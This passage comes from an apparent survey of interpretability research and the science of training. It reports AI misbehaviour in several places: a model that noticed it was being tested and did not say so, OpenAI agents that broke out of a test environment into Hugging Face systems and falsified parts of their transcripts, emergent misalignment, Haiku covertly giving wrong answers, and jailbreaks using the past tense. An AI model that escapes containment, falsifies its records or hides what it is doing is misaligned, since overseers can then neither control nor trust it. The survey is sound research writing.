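Reinforcement learning trains the describing part and the reconstructor together to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one under study. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear step converts its activity at the last token into the reconstructed activation. Training was unstable when both parts began as exact copies of the model, so they are first trained on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

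In three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, even though nothing in the training rewards truth or readability. They used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. They checked such findings with other methods.

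Those checks are important because a false description can still allow accurate reconstruction. The verbaliser could write "the user is a dentist" whenever the text is about poison, and if the reconstructor had learned to interpret this phrase as poison, the reconstruction would be excellent. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such private codes consistently developed in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the usual training method made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also increased the number of unsupported details. Chen's alternative, which takes into account the whole range of activations that a description could fit, slowed the growth of these details without losing the usefulness.

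*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes activation oracles trained on the activations of models that keep a word secret. Such an oracle can learn to miss the word it is supposed to find.

### Random networks

In the randomisation tests for saliency maps, researchers scrambled a network's weights to see whether the map changed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They fitted autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they gave trained models fresh random noise in place of each token.

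Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then had to use only that description to tell passages with the feature's activating words highlighted from passages with other words highlighted. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

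Features found in a random network may be real. Random weights preserve a lot of information about which word came in, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" and a describer can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, presumably because they were more abstract. A high score therefore shows that a feature has a good label, but not that the model learned the feature.

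Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features, using artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers made by mixing about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but the best recovered only 43% of the true directions. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

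Researchers compared normal autoencoders on real models with versions in which some parts had to stay random or nearly random. For interpretability, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. For editing specific facts using features, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. One of the restricted versions could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves some room for learning. Even so, scores this close are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

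### Random seeds

If there were one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

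Autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. Training more autoencoders did not solve the problem. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others, though many of these had good descriptions. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent between seeds, so the figures depend partly on the design.

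Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make this look less serious. They found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually, but as a group they often cover the same part of the space. Similarly, we can describe any position on the same map by its distance east and north, or by its distance north-east and north-west.

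Harm pressure shows why this matters less for some purposes than for others. Steering along the direction of Haiku's refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and this result would hold even if a crosscoder with another seed had split the feature in two or missed it, because the result is about Haiku and not the crosscoder. That possibility would, however, undermine a claim that no other feature is involved, because such a claim requires a complete list of features.

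### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same doubt applies to circuits. The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

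One algorithm computes the third and fourth columns and answers 1 when the third is 1 and the fourth is 0. Another computes the fifth and sixth columns and answers 1 when either is 1. The two algorithms give identical outputs, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out which one it uses, if either.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether examining a model's inner workings is enough to explain it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation, which they did in two ways.

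They first looked for circuits by cutting out parts of the network and checking whether the rest still gave the right outputs. Many different circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed every test, and each matched several different groups of neurons.

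A network with only four possible inputs gives few chances to rule out false explanations. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, which should eliminate many of them, but it also has far more parts that could form a circuit. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. It may be enough for an explanation to predict the behaviour or let someone control it, and Goel and colleagues' account of harm pressure does well by that standard even if a rival account exists.

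Nobody can check every candidate circuit in a large model. Pythia-1B has 144 components of the kind that researchers usually switch on and off, including attention heads, and these can be combined in 2¹⁴⁴ ways, a 44-digit number. A clever method can sometimes avoid checking every combination, but Méloux and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Adolfi and colleagues, say that listing all the circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable. Most methods instead estimate the importance of one component at a time, so they can easily miss components that duplicate each other.

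### Do these tools help to predict behaviour?

The harm-pressure experiment tested an explanation by intervening. Another test is whether a tool helps someone predict what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to behaviours that arose in ordinary use, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, gave the range of possible outputs for randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min". After an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

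Karvonen and colleagues collected many experiments like this and turned them into claims of the form "this edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. After removing vague, unrepeatable or confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

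A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on Gemma's activity. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
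|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Another AI model searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the results.

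The tools did influence the predictions, but the good and bad effects cancelled out. In one case Gemma, asked about the goals of Twitch streamers, looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of another tool in the prompt. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed the default setting and answered correctly.

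The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, the researchers found an explicit statement of this link for only three.

These tools have done better in tests where an agent must discover a secret that researchers trained into a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the original models with versions trained to conceal a word, and recovered the word in most cases. A planted secret is easier to notice because it shows up in the model's activity but not in the conversation. In Karvonen and colleagues' cases, the cause was already in the conversation, and the difficulty was recognising it as the cause.

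Tools might still suggest explanations that nobody has thought of, but in four published cases a tool wasn't needed to come up with the explanation. In each case, a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model writing a couplet had already represented a possible rhyme at the end of the first line. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts in every case. A tool may still help to confirm such a guess. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that trained tools do not yet find much more than a search through their own training data would.

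The experiment's main limitation is that predictors could read activity but not change it. Changing the prompt would have given away the answer, and changing the activity would nearly have done so. This restriction excludes the kind of evidence that made the harm-pressure account convincing. Anyone could have predicted from the outputs that removing the threatening sentence would restore Haiku's accuracy, but the tracing showed that changing one feature would do nearly the same with the sentence still there.

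### Are individual neurons legible?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they believed that neurons were too tangled to read directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this belief was largely mistaken. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for tangling in the image network InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to poor architecture and weak tools rather than superposition. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

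Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. In Cammarata's view, many apparent mixtures of jobs are extensions of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

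*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This gives some support to the idea that each neuron has only one job, but a neuron could still have different jobs in different texts.

Critics mostly dispute how much follows from the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting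 but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. Cammarata accepts that the work is not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% can both be right, because labelling a part is much easier than knowing what it does together with the others. In Nanda's own network for addition modulo 113, for example, most neurons closely followed a simple wave. Someone who had labelled each of them "a wave of frequency 14" or "a wave of frequency 35" would still not have known that the network was adding.

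The 90% figure is also uncertain. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the number depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what counts as one job. Given Heap and colleagues' results, it would be useful to run the same audit on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights. If many of its neurons also seemed to have one main job, the figure would be weaker evidence of what the model has learned.

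### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with experiments to measure progress. One reason, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These involve large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length, rather than answering a question with two possible answers.

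Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main goal used to be to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

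Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. AI systems have also been involved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what led to them.

Henry describes such a case, in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR, one of the two investigating organisations, found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors, by contrast, had reliable transcripts. When a transcript may be false, even an unreliable reading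 of the model's internal activity could add information, although nobody has shown how much.

Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate model activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. This seems about right given the evidence so far. A monitor can be useful without a complete or unique account of the model if it sometimes raises a justified alarm that people then check by other means.

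### Why the circuit is there

If researchers found the complete circuit for harm pressure, with every feature and connection, and no other circuit fit as well, they could explain each of Haiku's answers to the 129 questions. They still couldn't explain why Haiku has this circuit.

The circuit could have arisen in at least two ways. Perhaps some of the training data rewarded wrong answers to people with bad intentions, so Haiku learned to withhold the right answer. Or perhaps training only rewarded open refusals in ordinary conversation, and the features it produced happen to disrupt attention when the only possible answers are A and B. The finished circuit could be the same in both cases, and it could also contain parts left over from an earlier stage of training.

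The difference matters to a developer who wants the next model to refuse openly instead of giving a wrong answer. If the data taught withholding, she should find and remove the examples responsible. If the behaviour is a side effect, there are no such examples, and she might add questions of this kind to the training data with an open refusal as the correct response. To find out which, she would have to search the data, test earlier checkpoints or train another model with something changed.

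## How much can be explained before training begins?

The developer who wants her next model to refuse harmful requests openly would like to know, before she pays for the training run, whether her new data will make it do so.

In a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Biderman and colleagues say they think a science of AI should be able to answer such questions. They describe three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, ideally before the run begins. The second is to intervene, by noticing that a run is heading toward a bad result and redirecting it. The third is to design training, by choosing the desired properties first and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

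Biderman and colleagues regard the ability to predict a property or find a recipe as a necessary sign of understanding, but not a sufficient one. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a recipe by trying enough settings, and still have no idea why it works.

### Scaling laws

Prediction before training works best for the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They found that a short formula describes the final loss well:

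loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. Fitting the formula to the measured losses gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

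For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. A model with this loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to make the risky prediction that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, an existing model from their company, DeepMind, would be better for the same compute if trained on over four times as much text. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had encouraged developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. Hoffmann's team trained the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

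### Two fits and two pieces of advice

The constants later turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published version worse. For the same model of 70 billion weights, the two sets of constants give:

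| | Original constants | Revised constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an ideal model | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Cost of limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Improvement from doubling the weights | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Improvement from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

The two predictions are close, but they lead to different advice. Given twice the compute, a developer using the original constants would put the extra into data, while one using the revised constants would increase data and weights about equally. The best ratio under the revised fit is roughly 20 tokens per weight, which matches Chinchilla and the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Under the original fit, it is about 70. A formula can therefore predict one model's loss well and still be wrong about what would happen if the model were trained differently.

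The problem gets worse further from the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of scaling experiments and searched for curves that fit each set at least as well as the curve found by the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this difference comes from poor fitting, which a better algorithm can fix. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

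*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in a popular shortcut, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute.

Small experiments can also fail to show any scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million weights, using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With only 4 combinations for each model size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A badly tuned small model makes the whole curve misleading, and small models are harder to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

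### From loss to abilities

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark scores directly from the training compute C:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Suppose a model scores 50% and the exponent α is 0.3. Ten times the compute halves the negative logarithm of the score, which raises the score to 71%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84%.

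The team fitted the formula on smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The formula is accurate enough to be useful, but the team fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. It therefore describes how an ability improves once it has appeared, but is much less useful for predicting when it will appear.

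Other evidence is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a simple linear trend closely fitted only 39% of cases, and small changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. Choosing between datasets is easier than predicting a score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a project that compared 25 datasets of training text. For several well-known benchmarks, researchers could use tiny models trained with 0.01% of the final compute to predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time.

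All these forecasts concern pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change performance substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same.

The most accurate way to forecast a model's performance may also explain the least. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how other networks will score, using their accuracy and losses so far. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. It is what Biderman and colleagues warn about, because anyone who wants to know why a score will rise now has to explain two opaque networks.

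### Deep linear networks

In some simple networks, theory can both predict and explain how training proceeds. Saxe and colleagues showed this in 2014 for deep linear networks, which only pass their input through several layers of weights. Stacking linear layers changes how a network learns but does not let it compute anything a single layer couldn't.

Each pattern in the data links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. In a table of living things and their properties, the difference between plants and animals is a strong pattern because it affects many properties, while the difference between a robin and a canary is a weak one. Formally, a pattern's strength s is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.

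Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the starting weights line up with the patterns, and that the learning rate is very small. A two-layer network then learns each pattern separately, as if it had a tiny network of its own with two weights, a and b, and the loss ½(ab − s)². We can write u for the product ab, which is how much of the pattern the network has learned. If a and b start out equal, gradient descent gives

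du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Learning is slow at first because u is close to zero and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. It speeds up as both weights grow, and stops when u reaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) × e^(−2st))

Here u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 3 and a pattern of strength 1 develop as follows:

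| Time t | Share learned, s = 3 | Share learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 57% | 7% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 36% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it has learned half of the weak one. It has learned half of a pattern at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s, which is 0.95 for the strong pattern and 2.30 for the weak one. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 95 and 230 steps.

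We can also use the theory to find the cause of the delay. In a network with only one layer, the equation is du/dt = s − u, and every pattern reaches its halfway point at the same time, t = 0.69. So the strong pattern comes first because of the second layer. Lowering u₀ from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the halfway points to 1.33 and 3.45 and widens the gap between them. A curve fitted to past runs could match the table, but we couldn't use it to predict the effect of removing a layer.

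### Simple patterns first

Real networks, which are nonlinear, also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained to classify data first rely on the average of each class, then on how the inputs vary together, and only later on more complex statistics.

Language models do something similar with words. A 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that very early in training, a model's predictions depend mostly on how common each token is. They then depend on which token tends to follow the previous one, then on which tends to follow the previous two, and so on. After "Happy New", for example, a model would first favour "the", then "York" and then "Year". This order holds across model sizes and architectures, and it agrees with the first stage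 that Hoogland and colleagues found in their small language model.

This resembles Saxe and colleagues' result, but their equations do not cover transformers. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may instead learn the most frequent patterns in the data first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. One could test this with artificial data in which a complicated pattern is common and a simple one is rare.

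Much about how networks learn is still unexplained. For example, OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, appears to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, so its early predictions look like flattened versions of the final ones. Biderman and colleagues ask whether any existing theory of simplicity bias could have predicted this.

### Where a scaling exponent comes from

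*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains part of a scaling law using the idea that models gradually learn to use longer contexts. It considers the case where only the amount of data limits the model.

Their argument has three steps. First, tokens that are farther apart are less strongly correlated, and the correlation at a distance of n tokens falls roughly as n^(−β). (This β is not the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.) Second, in a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can only learn from correlations that stand out from the noise, so the longest useful distance is where the two are equal:

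n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

Third, knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), so if the model can use n* tokens, its avoidable loss is

loss − minimum ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

With made-up values of β = 0.75 and γ = 0.3, the exponent is 0.2. Ten times as much text would then let the model use a context 4.6 times as long and reduce its avoidable loss by 37%.

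Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, and on Wikipedia articles. The slopes it predicted closely matched those of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch. The formula comes much closer to explaining the slope than a fitted exponent does, because it specifies which properties of the text produce the slope. Someone could change those properties and check whether the slope changes as predicted.

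The account still depends partly on training, though, because the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Nobody can measure γ by counting, since most long sequences of words occur only once. The argument also assumes that a model quickly makes good use of the context available to it, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. It is not yet known whether the argument works for the mixed data of a large commercial model.

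### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see such work as the start of a new science they call learning mechanics. Like physicists, they want to derive laws from first principles and check them with measurements. The programme includes solvable cases such as deep linear networks, empirical regularities such as scaling laws, and the central flows that describe the average path of training.

Engineers already use one such result before training. The best learning rate for a network usually falls as the network gets wider, that is, as it has more neurons per layer. We can see why by extending the one-weight network from the beginning. Its input was 2, and it diverged at any learning rate above 0.25. If we put 100 such weights side by side and add up their outputs, each step changes the total 100 times as much, so the limit drops to 0.0025.

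Real networks have many layers that need different corrections. A set of rules called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, specifies how the starting weights and learning rates should change with width. A team can then tune the learning rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use nearly the same value for a wide one. The rules come from studying networks of infinite width, and the theory doesn't fully explain why they work so well at the widths people use.

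Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. Their ten open problems include finding a solvable model that is deep and fully nonlinear, developing a theory of the structure in natural data, and defining a feature precisely. They also want to predict scaling exponents in realistic settings and explain why some optimisers work better than others. They expect learning mechanics to solve these problems within the next decade.

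Even then, learning mechanics might not help the developer who wants open refusals. It deals with quantities such as loss, curvature and width, and Simon and colleagues accept that it is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They hope mechanistic interpretability will connect these quantities to meaning.

### Which texts will a model memorise?

Language models can repeat some of their training texts word for word, which is a problem if those texts contain private information. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues asked whether anyone could predict, from a dataset in a fixed order, which sequences a large model would memorise. They tried smaller models and partly trained versions of the large one, but concluded that neither was good enough, and the problem is still open. The partly trained versions did better, but they exist only once training has begun.

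High average accuracy would not show that someone can predict which training sequences a model will memorise. If the model memorises 1% of them, someone who predicts that it will memorise none is right about 99% of the sequences but has identified none of the memorised ones.

Researchers know several things that affect memorisation, but no theory yet combines them into a forecast for a particular sentence. Biderman and colleagues report that a model usually has to see a text many times to memorise it, and that apparent exceptions are often texts built from a common template. Models are more likely to remember texts that come later in training. Yet they also seem to absorb text most readily when they are 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that, possibly because a model first has to learn enough of the language to store a sentence efficiently.

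### Choosing a rate of social bias

When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not change the model. Biderman and colleagues ask how training could produce the desired result instead. For example, if a developer wants the share of women among generated pictures of each profession to match official employment statistics, what share of the training pictures should show women?

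Giving the training data the same share that the developer wants in the generated pictures does not work. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose 60% of the training pictures of some profession show women, and the generator exaggerates common outcomes by squaring the odds. The odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, so 69% of the generated pictures show women. To get 60%, the developer would need women in about 55% of the training pictures.

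We can easily work this out when we know the rule, but nobody knows the rule for a real system. Hall and colleagues found in 2022 that image classifiers amplify bias mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than what the classifier is supposed to identify. A language model goes through several stages of training, and each could strengthen or weaken the bias left by the previous one. Developers can still adjust the data, retrain and measure again, but Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that produces a chosen rate.

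### Emergent misalignment

In these two cases, researchers at least knew what they wanted to predict. In 2025 Betley and colleagues came across a change that hardly anyone would have thought to look for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On eight selected open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated this one very surprising.

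The effect is known as emergent misalignment. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the fine-tuned model behaved normally elsewhere. The code alone therefore did not cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later explained part of this by using a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such fine-tuning. They found that a feature linked to toxic characters in the pretraining text became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning seems to make the model act more like a kind of character it already represents, which is also the idea behind persona vectors.

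The remaining question is why the model does not learn only to write insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied this with models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which also become broadly misaligned. To train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other topics. This narrow solution needed larger weight changes to fit the training data equally well, and it was less stable when they disturbed the weights. So these models appear to learn to give harmful answers in general more easily than to give them about one subject.

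This looks like another form of simplicity bias, and it explains the known cases well, but it is harder to use for predictions before training. What counts as simple depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so a developer would need to know which general traits her model can adopt with small weight changes, and which of them her data would reward. Bhalla and colleagues' forecasts of what preference data will teach are a step in this direction.

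### Is a theory worth waiting for?

Many engineers would say they can do without a theory. Models have improved enormously through large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after the fact. Biderman and colleagues accept this, but argue that success at one scale doesn't reliably predict success at the next. The history of scaling laws supports both sides. The Chinchilla scaling law came from measurement and curve fitting, with no theory of why the exponents have the values they do. But the same approach had earlier led companies to train models that were too large for their data, and it still gives developers no way to choose between curves that fit equally well. A theory that fixed even one exponent would rule out many of those curves.

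Others doubt that a theory is possible, because networks are too complex and training is too random. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of small parts of the process can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole, and μP is a convincing example. Randomness doesn't rule out a theory either, since thermodynamics and genetics both predict random processes well. This argument supports predictions about averages, but it offers less hope of predicting which sentence a model will memorise.

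A more urgent objection is that people already use these models, so developers cannot leave known safety problems alone while theorists work. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick repairs are often necessary, but point out that these repairs are fragile. Researchers have got around safety training by asking for harmful information in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and have weakened it by fine-tuning a model on harmless examples.

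These failures are a good reason to look for something better, but they do not show that a theory of training would provide it. So far the theory has been most successful with loss and learning rates, whereas safety depends on behaviour. In the meantime, developers will need to keep testing and repairing models. Testing and theory can also help each other, as they did with emergent misalignment. Researchers noticed the problem by testing a finished model, then began to explain it by studying what models learn easily during fine-tuning.

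## Can a model be trained so that its explanation is built in?

Developers can restrict the kind of model that training produces, even when they cannot predict the exact result. They can require the finished model to be a short list of rules, for example, or to compute every answer from a set of named concepts. The explanation is then part of the model, so nobody has to work it out afterwards.

### Rudin's argument

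*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for this approach. Rudin objects to training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't match the first everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

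An explanation can agree closely with a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to study COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin recommends models that people can read. An algorithm called CORELS, for example, searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

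error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
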